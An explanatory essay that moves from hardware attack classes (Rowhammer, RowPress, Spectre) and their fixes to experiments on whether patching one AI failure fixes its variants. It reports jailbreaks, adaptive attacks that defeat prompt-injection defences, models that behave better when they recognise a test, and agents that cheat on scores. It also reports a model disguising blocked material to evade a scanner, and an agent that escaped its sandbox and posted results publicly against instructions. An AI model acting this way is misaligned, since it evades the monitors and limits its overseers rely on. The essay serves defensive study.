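Qureshi and Qazi found that an attacker can exploit this order. The queue holds addresses but no counts, so the last row has to wait for all the others, however often an attacker activates it in the meantime. With eight places in the queue and four refresh intervals per row, the wait lasts 32 intervals. At 32 activations per interval, which is slow enough to avoid an overflow, the last row receives 1,024 activations on top of the 128 that put it in the queue, for a total of 1,152, or nine times the intended limit.

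In *QPRAC*, Woo, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified another weakness, which appears when Panopticon is combined with the 180-nanosecond delay that the standard allows after an alert. If the queue is full, a row can cross its threshold during the delay without getting a place. Panopticon then doesn't try to queue the row again until its count has risen by another full step, when the same thing can happen. According to their analysis, with a four-place queue, a row could receive more than 100,000 activations without its neighbours getting an extra refresh. Checking the full count at every activation would close this gap, but a related attack would still reach 1,283 activations at a threshold of 512.

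In both attacks the counts were correct, but the chip failed to act on them in time. QPRAC therefore replaces the simple queue with one that keeps the rows with the highest counts. MOAT tracks a single row per bank and sends an alert as soon as a row reaches a fixed limit. With that limit at 64, Qureshi and Qazi calculate that MOAT protects memory that withstands 99 activations. The margin of 35 is needed because the standard permits some activations around each alert. For the same reason, they consider it impractical to protect memory that withstands fewer than 50.

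Current chips are much less sensitive. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) cites measurements of 5,000 to 12,000 activations for DDR5 and reports that the industry does not expect the figure to fall below a few thousand. A well-designed version of PRAC should therefore stop ordinary Rowhammer with a wide margin.

However, JEDEC specified only the counters and the alert and left the rest of the design to memory vendors, so a product with PRAC may still repeat Panopticon's mistakes. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, one version of PRAC with a threshold of 128 allowed bit flips in 15 of 56 ordinary workloads, while a different design, Chronus, allowed none.

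### The cost of counting, and the memory without it

Updating the counters slows memory even when nobody is attacking, because closing a row takes 36 nanoseconds instead of 16. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4%, and *CnC-PRAC* (Lin, Woo and colleagues, 2025) gives almost 10% for MOAT and QPRAC. The original MOAT and QPRAC papers reported only 0.28% and 0.8%. These lower figures seem to include the pauses caused by alerts but not the longer timings, so the higher ones are a better guide to the slowdown a buyer would see.

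Designers can avoid most of this slowdown by storing the counters in a separate part of the chip, as Chronus does, and updating them while the chip reads the data. That uses more energy, because the chip has to open a second row for each update. CnC-PRAC reduces the extra energy to about 1% by making several updates together.

Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) point out in *PVAC* that a refresh also activates a row and raises its counter, but only the special commands after an alert reset the counter. In their model of idle memory, the first counters reached a threshold of 64 after about two seconds. The resulting alerts cut the available bandwidth from 92% to 21% for one refresh period. A higher threshold would make this rarer. Kim and colleagues propose counting how often a row's neighbours have disturbed it, and resetting the count whenever the row itself is activated. This is closer to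 the physical process, because activating a row restores its charge.

The pauses also reveal information. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes how one program can trigger alerts deliberately while another detects the delays, so the two can communicate secretly at up to 123.6 kilobits per second. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) also presents a covert channel based on PRAC. The fix introduced this problem, but it is much smaller than an attacker changing a victim's data, because the two programs have to cooperate.

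PRAC's biggest limitation for now is that it is optional and its counters cannot be added to existing modules. Taneja and Qureshi note that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers. DDR5 modules without adequate protection, such as those vulnerable to Phoenix, may therefore stay in use for more than a decade.

For such modules, the defence has to be in the memory controller. Microsoft has deployed one called Sigries in its Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries counts activations with a small tracker and, if the tracker overflows, switches to refreshing the neighbours of randomly selected rows. Each method is safe if every row starts with a count of zero. Taneja and Qureshi argue that this condition fails when Sigries switches back to the tracker, because a row may already have received hundreds of activations. They estimate that an attacker who exploits the switches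 in several parts of the memory in turn could cause a failure within about a second, compared with 13 years for random selection alone. They had to infer the settings because Microsoft has not published them, and their estimate was not demonstrated on a Cobalt processor.

### RowPress and the wrong unit of counting

PRAC uses the number of activations to measure the danger to neighbouring rows. Luo, Olgun and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *RowPress* that this measure is incomplete, because a row also disturbs its neighbours while it stays open. An attacker can therefore flip bits with fewer activations by keeping the row open longer.

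"RowPress" tested 164 DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers. When each activation kept a row open for 7.8 microseconds, the normal interval between refresh commands, the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell by a factor of 17.6 on average. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest time the DDR4 standard allows, it fell by a factor of 159. In an extreme test at 30 milliseconds, a single activation was enough on some chips.

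If a chip withstands 4,800 ordinary activations, its vendor might set the alert at 3,000. But if each activation keeps the row open for 7.8 microseconds, a bit could flip after about 270 activations, assuming the average reduction in the number needed. That is long before the alert.

RowPress also worked on a complete computer whose memory had Rowhammer protection. A program read many parts of the same row, which made the memory controller keep that row open. The program flipped bits where a conventional Rowhammer program could not, although Luo and colleagues did not develop it into a full attack.

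Whether RowPress is a variant of Rowhammer depends on how the class is defined. The physical mechanisms probably differ, because fewer than 0.013% of the cells that failed under RowPress also failed under Rowhammer, and temperature affected the two differently. But if the class includes all attacks that change data by using nearby rows, RowPress belongs to it. Customers who buy protected memory presumably expect protection against this broader class. Manufacturers had reason to know about the gap, because two earlier Micron patents mention the effect as "RAS Clobber".

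MOAT, QPRAC and PVAC all leave RowPress to other defences. The simplest of these limits how long a row can stay open and lowers the activation threshold to match. *ImPress* (Qureshi, Saxena and Jaleel, 2024) calculates from the RowPress data that with a limit of 186 nanoseconds, a defence has to act at 62% of the original threshold. A stricter limit of 66 nanoseconds allows a higher threshold but causes an average slowdown of 10% in programs that read long stretches of memory. The memory controller has to set the limit, and the current standard provides no way to tell a tracker inside the chip what it is.

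ImPress instead converts the time a row stays open into equivalent activations. Its simpler version counts every full 48 nanoseconds as one more activation. A row that stays open for 7.8 microseconds therefore counts about 162 times, far more than the measured factor of 17.6, so the rule is conservative for long openings. It can miss openings that cover only part of a period, which reduces the threshold it can protect by a factor of 1.35 to 2. A more precise version avoids this loss by counting fractions of an activation, but its tracker needs about a quarter more storage.

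### ColumnDisturb and rows far away

Even a counter that includes open time is designed for victims close to the row in use. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports a disturbance that reaches much farther. The cells in a column share a wire, called a bitline, through which the chip reads them. Opening a row changes the voltage on the bitlines, and doing so repeatedly can disturb other cells connected to them. In the tested chips, one row could affect up to 3,072 rows in three neighbouring sections of the memory.

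| Effect | Published | What disturbs the cells | Rows affected | Would a count for each row be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | 2014 | Opening a nearby row many times | A few on each side | Yes, if the chip acts in time |
| RowPress | 2023 | Keeping a nearby row open | A few on each side | Only if the count includes open time |
| ColumnDisturb | 2025 | Voltage changes on shared column wires | Up to 3,072 | Not at a reasonable cost |

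ColumnDisturb is not yet a practical threat on most memory. Yüksel and colleagues tested 216 DDR4 chips and four chips of another type, and found the effect in products from all three major manufacturers. But only one module produced errors within the normal 64-millisecond refresh period, and it took 63.6 milliseconds to do so. It is more worrying that newer chips failed up to five times sooner than older ones.

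*ColumnKeeper* (Kakolyris, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) explains why adapting PRAC would add a lot of overhead. In the shortest time that produces an error, an attacker could make roughly a million activations and spread them over the 1,024 rows of one section. The chip would therefore have to refresh some 3,000 rows whenever any row reached only about 1,000 activations.

Kakolyris and colleagues propose counting activations for each section of memory and refreshing its rows one by one as the count rises. In their simulations, this slowed single programs by 0.15% at the current threshold and by 1.7% if the threshold fell to an eighth of that. Refreshing all memory more often would barely reduce performance at the current threshold, but would cut it by more than half at the lower one.

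### Contracts and proofs for speculation

The main fixes for Spectre v2 relied on assumptions about what an attacker could do to the branch predictor, and researchers kept finding cases where those assumptions failed. A different approach is to specify in advance what a processor may reveal while it speculates, and then write programs that keep secrets out of that information. In 2021, Marco Guarnieri and others proposed writing these specifications as contracts between hardware and software.

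Under a typical contract, an attacker may learn which memory addresses a program uses and which way its branches go, but nothing else. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, describe two levels of protection that software can provide on this basis:

- With speculative constant-time, secrets never influence addresses or branches, even on a wrongly predicted path. This suits encryption software, whose developers know which values are secret.
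- With speculative sandboxing, wrong predictions must not reveal any data that the program does not read in correct execution. Developers don't have to mark secrets, but secrets that the program reads normally have no protection.

*(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving the first property. In one of its examples, a program stores a secret in a list, overwrites the list with public data in a loop, and then uses one of the entries as an address. In correct execution, the loop has overwritten the secret by then. If the processor wrongly predicts that the loop will end immediately, it uses the secret as an address and leaves a trace in the cache.

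To detect such errors, they transform the program so that it takes an additional input, a list of predictions chosen by the attacker, and follows these predictions at every branch. This turns speculation into ordinary execution, which existing tools can check. They prove that the original program is secure under speculation if and only if the transformed program keeps secrets out of its memory addresses and branch conditions in normal execution. The method therefore neither misses a leak within the model nor rejects a safe program, although the tool that checks the transformed program can have its own limits.

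The proof assumes that the attacker can choose the predicted outcome of every conditional branch, so a new way of training the branch predictor cannot invalidate it. The Spectre variant 2 fixes lacked this protection. The main result covers variant 1, and the paper extends it to variant 4, in which a read runs before an earlier write to the same address and picks up old data.

Davoli and colleagues cite an average slowdown of about 300% for stopping speculation after every branch, and 150% for a thorough software method that masks values after a wrong prediction. They propose a new processor instruction, dfence, that holds back a single value until the processor has confirmed that it is correct. Their compiler check treats every value read from memory as possibly secret during speculation, and rejects the program if it uses one as an address without a dfence. On an experimental processor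 running encryption software, the average slowdown was below 1%. The 300% and 150% figures come from general programs, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. No commercial processor has the instruction yet.

The guarantees cover only the attacks included in the model. Davoli and colleagues assume that other defences protect indirect branches and returns, so their guarantees don't cover Spectre v2 attacks. They also exclude measurements of power use, changes in processor frequency, and prefetchers that treat data as addresses. A proof about one program doesn't protect it if the processor violates the contract, for instance by passing the program's data to another program, as in the data-sampling attacks.

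Testing can reveal some of these breaches. Revizor, the tool that found AMD's transient scheduler attacks, in effect tests processors against such a contract. A pass means only that the tool found no violation under the conditions it tried, but the contract still makes a manufacturer's claim precise enough for outsiders to refute.

### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read past the end of a list or use memory it has already freed. Memory-safe languages rule out both errors. Some check that each position a program uses is within the list, and free memory automatically once nothing refers to it. Rust's compiler also refuses to build a program in which a reference could outlive its data. These measures block a whole class of mistakes, including ones nobody has discovered.

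Google has reported that memory-safety flaws make up a much smaller share of Android's vulnerabilities since it began writing new code in memory-safe languages. A fall in the share is weaker evidence than a fall in the number, because the share also drops if people find more flaws of other kinds. The number could also fall because of better automatic testing or the slow depletion of old flaws that Ozment and Schechter observed in OpenBSD. Comparing new Rust code with new C++ code in the same product is more informative, since both receive similar testing and have had equally little time for repairs, though developers may choose different languages for different tasks.

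The mechanism is a stronger reason to expect a lasting effect. A compiler that rejects every use of freed memory does so regardless of how an attacker would have reached it, whereas the Internet Explorer patches protected particular variables and callbacks.

That example also shows where the guarantee can fail. JavaScript is memory-safe, but flaws in Internet Explorer's engine let scripts use freed memory. Rust programs can contain sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to ensure the safety that the compiler cannot check, and they often call older code in C. Davoli and colleagues note that a program that is memory-safe in normal execution may not be memory-safe when the processor speculatively executes a wrongly predicted path, as in Spectre variant 1.

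### When a class can close

A fix closes a class only if it removes something that every attack in the class needs. Frequent row activation seemed necessary for flipping bits until RowPress showed that keeping a row open for a long time could replace it. The proofs against Spectre variant 1 are more robust because they require that nothing secret reaches an address or a branch, however the attacker obtained the wrong prediction. Designers can test a proposed cause by asking whether an attack could still work without it. Micron's patents suggest that part of the answer for Rowhammer was available before PRAC existed.

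The fix also has to cover every path to the cause, including those the fix itself creates, such as Panopticon's full queue and the switch between modes in Sigries. Coverage is much easier to verify when every access has to pass through a single point, such as a compiler that checks the whole program, than when developers have to find vulnerable places one by one, as Linux developers do for Spectre variant 1.

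Finally, someone has to accept a fix's drawbacks. PRAC slows every user's memory, whether or not anyone attacks it, and a vendor that leaves it out can sell a faster product. Stopping speculation at every branch has been an option since 2018, but few users would accept programs that take four times as long to run. Designs that slow programs less, such as dfence, require manufacturers to change their processors before software developers can benefit.

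These conditions are easier to meet in new products than in old ones, so a fix can end a class of attacks on newer generations while attacks on older ones continue. A fix can also protect only part of a product. On newer AMD processors, for example, Spectre v2 attacks on the kernel can exploit only return instructions.

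## Experiments on whether fixing one AI failure fixes its variants

Engineers can block a whole class of hardware attacks if they know something that every attack in the class needs. AI developers rarely know what all the variants of a failure depend on, so they have to find out by experiment which variants a patch fixes.

In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case provided an exploit. Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, but it trained an improved classifier, a small AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. In its announcement, Anthropic claimed success against the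 specific technique in Amazon's report. Whether the classifier also stops variants of that technique is a separate question, which several research teams have studied for other patches.

### How developers patch a failure

Developers have several ways to patch a failure, and each has to generalise to something different.

| Patch | What it changes | What it has to generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on examples | How the model tends to behave | Situations unlike the examples |
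| Changed reward | Which behaviour training encourages | Other ways to score well without doing the task |
| Added classifier | Which requests and answers get through | The same harmful content in another form |
| Changed instructions | What the developer tells the model before each task | Requests that the instructions did not foresee |
| Narrower permissions | Which tools, files and accounts the model can use | Other permitted routes to the same result |

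Reinforcement learning gives a model a score, called a reward, for what it does, and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the model has found a loophole, such as altering a test instead of repairing the program being tested, developers can change the reward so that exploiting the loophole no longer earns a high score. The new reward may still have other loopholes.

Restricting permissions is the only patch in the table that does not depend on the model or a classifier judging a situation correctly. An assistant that cannot send e-mail cannot leak a file by e-mail, however an attacker words the request. It may still be able to leak the file through another tool, so developers have to check every remaining route.

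Classifiers can catch some variants if they also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and says that it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A variant that looks a little less suspicious than the original may still fall inside the margin, but more legitimate users also have their requests blocked.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity includes breadth, the number of different tasks on which one technique works. Breadth indicates how much harm a single unpatched technique could do, but not how many other techniques exist, so a patch for a very broad jailbreak may still block only that technique.

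### Held-out and adaptive tests

Researchers test patches on variants in two ways. In a held-out test, they use a fixed set of cases that were not used to make the patch. In an adaptive test, attackers try to defeat that specific patch and change their approach after each failure.

A held-out test estimates how often a patch fails on cases like those in the test. This is useful for failures that no one is trying to cause, such as a model inventing facts. If someone is trying to cause the failure, the average failure rate matters less than whether they can find any case that works. The 42 memory modules that withstood every known Rowhammer pattern, for example, had been tested only against a fixed set of patterns.

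Researchers have also repeatedly broken defences for image classifiers. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting them. Athalye and colleagues circumvented more defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that older attacks, properly tuned, could often defeat newer defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount much of this history and argue that developers of language-model defences have ignored it. Most of these developers test their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

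### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve recent defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as an e-mail to turn a model against its user. The researchers made variants with three kinds of automated search and held a contest with more than 500 participants. Both the programs and the people could use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

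Most of the defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks defeated most of them more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that change the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks and more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
- MetaSecAlign, which trains the model further on examples of attacks, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four classifiers failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

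The training-based defences used attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, training made models meaningfully robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack they generated.

Another defence, MELON, relies partly on keeping one of its checks secret from attackers. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. As with target row refresh, secrecy made the attack somewhat harder but did not make up for a weak defence.

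Contest participants still found attacks that the automated search missed. On a selection of defences and tasks, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who relied on the search alone would have overestimated the protection in the remaining 31%.

The study shows that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources and, for the classifiers, let the attacker see the classifier's confidence in each attempt. They tested different defences on different tasks, so PIGuard's rate of 71% does not prove that it is better than a classifier with 90%. They also consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the twelve defences narrows permissions, so the results are not evidence against that kind of patch.

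### Learning from a single observed attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a developer can learn from one successful attack. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they gave the defence one example, had a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks, and used these to update the defence. They compared five update methods on three models.

The best method retrained a classifier that screens requests. It reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same form by 99.6%, and that of variants, in which the researchers altered the form of each strategy, by 93.6%. The researchers prepared these variants themselves and did not adapt them to the retrained classifier. The classifier refused few additional harmless requests, so it had not simply become stricter about everything.

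Another method, which searched requests for telltale text patterns, also worked well on the original form of attack but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants. If Peng and colleagues had tested only the original form, the two methods would have looked more alike than they were.

A persistent attacker could still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If a variant succeeded half the time before the patch, it would succeed 3.2% of the time afterwards, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The true chance should be lower because real attempts are not independent: a classifier that blocks one request will probably block similar ones. But we can't calculate the true chance from the average over a fixed set of variants.

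The method also depends on noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it, but some kinds of harm are easier to recognise than others.

### Classifiers built from a description of the harm

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, whereas *Rapid Response* started from observed attacks. Anthropic used these rules, which it calls a constitution, to generate training examples for two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The classifiers therefore learn about a category of harm, and developers can update the rules when new threats appear.

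Anthropic reports that the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company also paid outsiders to try to break the system. In one early test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, using any technique they wanted. Only a universal jailbreak, one that produced detailed answers to all ten, counted as a full success. A bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

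Further testing revealed two groups of attacks that exploited the separate screening of requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This addressed a weakness both groups shared, so the developers did not have to block each technique separately.

The combined classifier took more compute to run. Two later versions reduced this by using a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. The probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, so together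 they caught more attacks.

Human testers created the attacks on every version and could adapt them. In the table, an attack is a serious vulnerability if it elicited answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
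| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, after about 1,736 hours of testing, but the counts are small. If it had been as weak as the separate classifiers, testers would have expected three or four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is better for the three newer versions combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce such a large improvement less than 5% of the time. This comparison is still rough because the versions protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between tests.

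The outcome also depends on who tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Anthropic's automated testing system found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology tests. Human testing alone can therefore make a classifier look stronger than it is.

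These results look much better than those of Nasr and colleagues, who found that even combinations of classifiers failed. The results differ partly because Nasr and colleagues counted each task separately, while Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as successful only if it worked on most of the questions. Most of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested were also small models trained on known attacks. The two studies are compatible if a well-resourced attacker can usually get some of what they want from a protected model but struggles to find one method that gets all of it.

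### Training a model to behave better

Fixed tests are better suited to failures that can occur without an attacker, such as deception. But a model can undermine a fixed test if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study in which they trained models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information. Covert actions became much rarer, but did not disappear, in scenarios that the training had not included. The researchers designed these scenarios, which did not adapt to the training. Models also took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and that part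 would not carry over to ordinary use.

The problem remains open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among the limits of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misbehaviour may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested repairs for ten failures, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and used the scores to improve their next proposal. The score for each failure was a root of the product of the improvements on three to five benchmarks. If any benchmark failed to improve, the score was zero, so an agent could not score well by repairing one form of the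 failure and ignoring the others.

Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark for the final test and never showed it to the agents. It had to involve the same mechanism as the others but differ in its scenarios, subject or format. For prompt injection, for example, the final test moved to a tool-using assistant. Most of these benchmarks came from earlier research by other teams, and none was changed in response to the repair.

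For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the result on the unseen benchmark. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also tested the repaired models with Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model invents new scenarios and converses with the model being tested. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure. Petri's auditor can respond to a model's replies, but the researchers did not instruct it to search for weaknesses in a particular repair.

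Another experiment showed how much this success depended on using several benchmarks. Agents optimised a repair for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The repair closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on another. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams that each worked on a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

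The results also depended on the training method. For sycophancy, ordinary training on good examples closed at most 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when the agents could choose any method. Much of the difference came from also training the model to keep its answers close to those of an unchanged copy of itself. This comparison covers one failure and one small model, with one run per condition, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat it on unseen cases.

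Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and they note that fixing one may not help with the other. Their final tests use an unseen benchmark, but it always tests the mechanism that the agents worked on. This limits the tests, because a developer who has observed one lie may not know which mechanism produced it, and could choose the wrong variants for both the repair and the test.

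Some repairs also improved the scores by making the model refuse more. In an experiment on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest safety score was 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected that version because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all their checks scored 21.6. They also rejected versions that showed more signs of recognising the test. A judge looked for those signs in the conversations, so the check could miss a model that recognised the test without showing it.

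AI agents that design the repairs can also cheat or make errors that go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and excluded these cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed. Fixed benchmarks reduce this risk for failures that are easy to measure, but not for failures that nobody knows how to measure yet.

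### One cause behind many failures

The single-benchmark repairs had little effect beyond the cases used to make them, but the effects of harmful training can spread much further. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect and partly reverses it. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it writes. They took the direction for honesty from the original model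 and tried two ways of applying it.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| After narrow training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| With steering, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| With steering, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Steering the model only toward honesty removed between two-fifths and half of its misaligned answers. This suggests that dishonesty and at least some of the other misbehaviour are connected inside the model. They cannot be the same thing, because honesty rose above its original level while much of the misalignment remained. The researchers chose the evaluations, and nobody adapted them to the steering, so the result does not show how the steered model would respond to an attacker.

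In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause by comparing how narrow training changed a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. They found moderate to high overlap between the changes. One would expect this if a shared internal change affected both sets of prompts, but overlap alone does not prove that such a change caused the misbehaviour. The misalignment was also much greater on some questions than on others.

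*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites related results from other researchers. Soligo, Turner and colleagues summarise their result in the title "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard". Tagade, Zhou and Feng reported that strengthening a model's sense of its own identity can reduce and reverse emergent misalignment.

If many failures share a cause, repairing them one at a time is inefficient and can be misleading. Suppose a developer notices that a model writes insecure code and trains it to write secure code. The model may then pass every coding test while the internal change behind the insecure code remains and leads to bad financial or medical advice. Each new failure would look like a separate flaw even though all of them had one cause, just as the thousands of leaking tests that Transynther found on Intel processors came from one design decision. The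 main argument for repairing the shared cause is that doing so could also prevent failures nobody has tested for.

The argument is weaker for failures whose origin is unknown. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers created the problem themselves, so they knew which training had caused it. A failure in a commercial model may have several causes, and a broad repair can have side effects. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once in the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of the 340 versions they tested improved on all ten, but 135 of the 340 became worse at withholding help with harmful activities.

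## What bursts imply for patching one known AI failure

In the patching studies, researchers had many variants on which to test a repair. A developer who has just discovered a failure usually has one case and a patch that stops it. The histories of Spectre and Rowhammer suggest what to expect next, in four steps:

1. The failure belongs to a class, and the developer does not know how many other failures the class contains.
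2. The developer designs the patch around the case that somebody noticed.
3. If the failure stops, this is good evidence that the patch works on that case, but weaker evidence about cases that differ from it.
4. The discovery also proves that the system can fail in this way, so the developer should expect more related failures than before.

Repairing a failure can leave the developer expecting more remaining failures than before, if the developer was unsure how common they were. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a system has 2 failures of some kind or 50, and that a round of testing has a 2% chance of finding each one. Before the test, the developer expects 26. Finding exactly one is about nine times as likely with 50 failures as with 2, so after repairing it the developer should expect about 44 more. A developer who already knew there were 50 would expect 49 to remain. A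 discovery therefore raises the estimate most when the kind of failure is new, as Meltdown was when specialists thought it was a one-off.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to expect the next failure to resemble the last. The article considers a system that chooses whatever action scores highest on some criterion. If that action is harmful, developers can add a penalty to rule it out. The other actions are still ranked as before, so the system may next choose the most similar action that the penalty does not cover. For example, if a system meant to make people happy is barred from giving them a certain drug, it might give them a similar one. Adding more penalties may only repeat the problem, because developers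 are listing what they do not want and cannot yet fully describe what they do want.

A reader's comment on the essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked one of its strategies and the program found another close to it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. A model built for long tasks tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the blocked material and wrote in its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. The scanner had blocked one form of the action, but the solutions were still useful for the task.

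Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) divides the skill of building secure systems into two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining what an adversary might do and blocking it. The harder part is designing a system whose security depends on as few assumptions as possible. Target row refresh was weak in this respect, because its security depended on attackers using only a few rows. Yudkowsky warns that developers who have only the easier skill can overestimate their own safety. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that builders of a very new kind of system have to invent their own precautions, while builders of a simple internet service can look up established ones.

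A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* objects that companies accept a small loss to fraud each year rather than close every loophole, because stricter precautions would cost more. Developers can sensibly treat AI failures that do limited harm, such as excessive flattery, the same way. But the reader assumes that losses are unlikely to grow a hundredfold, and developers cannot assume this about a failure that lets an AI system break into other companies.

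### How AI systems differ from hardware

Unlike a microcode update, which does only what its engineers wrote, training can change a model's behaviour in situations nobody listed. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether developers could give a system enough example patches for it to infer the rest, without teaching it to manipulate the people who judge it. One commenter adds that developers often know a system well enough to write a fairly general patch by hand.

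The repairs that Chen and colleagues tested generalised, but mainly when developed on several benchmarks. A developer who has observed only one failure lacks that variety until somebody collects or invents variants. Generalisation can also spread unwanted behaviour. OpenAI believes that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools, began to communicate without permission because earlier training had taught them to work together.

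Another advantage of AI systems is that they can be replaced quickly. Vulnerable memory modules may stay in use for more than a decade, while a developer can withdraw a model after a few months, along with the failures that depend on it. But a more capable successor can also fail where the old model did not. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment in which a model can run code. The new long-task model searched for an hour, found a weakness and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions said to post them only internally. A successor may also behave better, but the developer has to repeat the tests to find out, because tests on the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one.

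Many AI failures also have no attacker. Skilled researchers searched for ways around the Spectre fixes, but a model can invent a legal citation without anyone tricking it. A held-out test suits such failures, so this objection to the hardware comparison is sound unless the model itself searches for a way around the fix.

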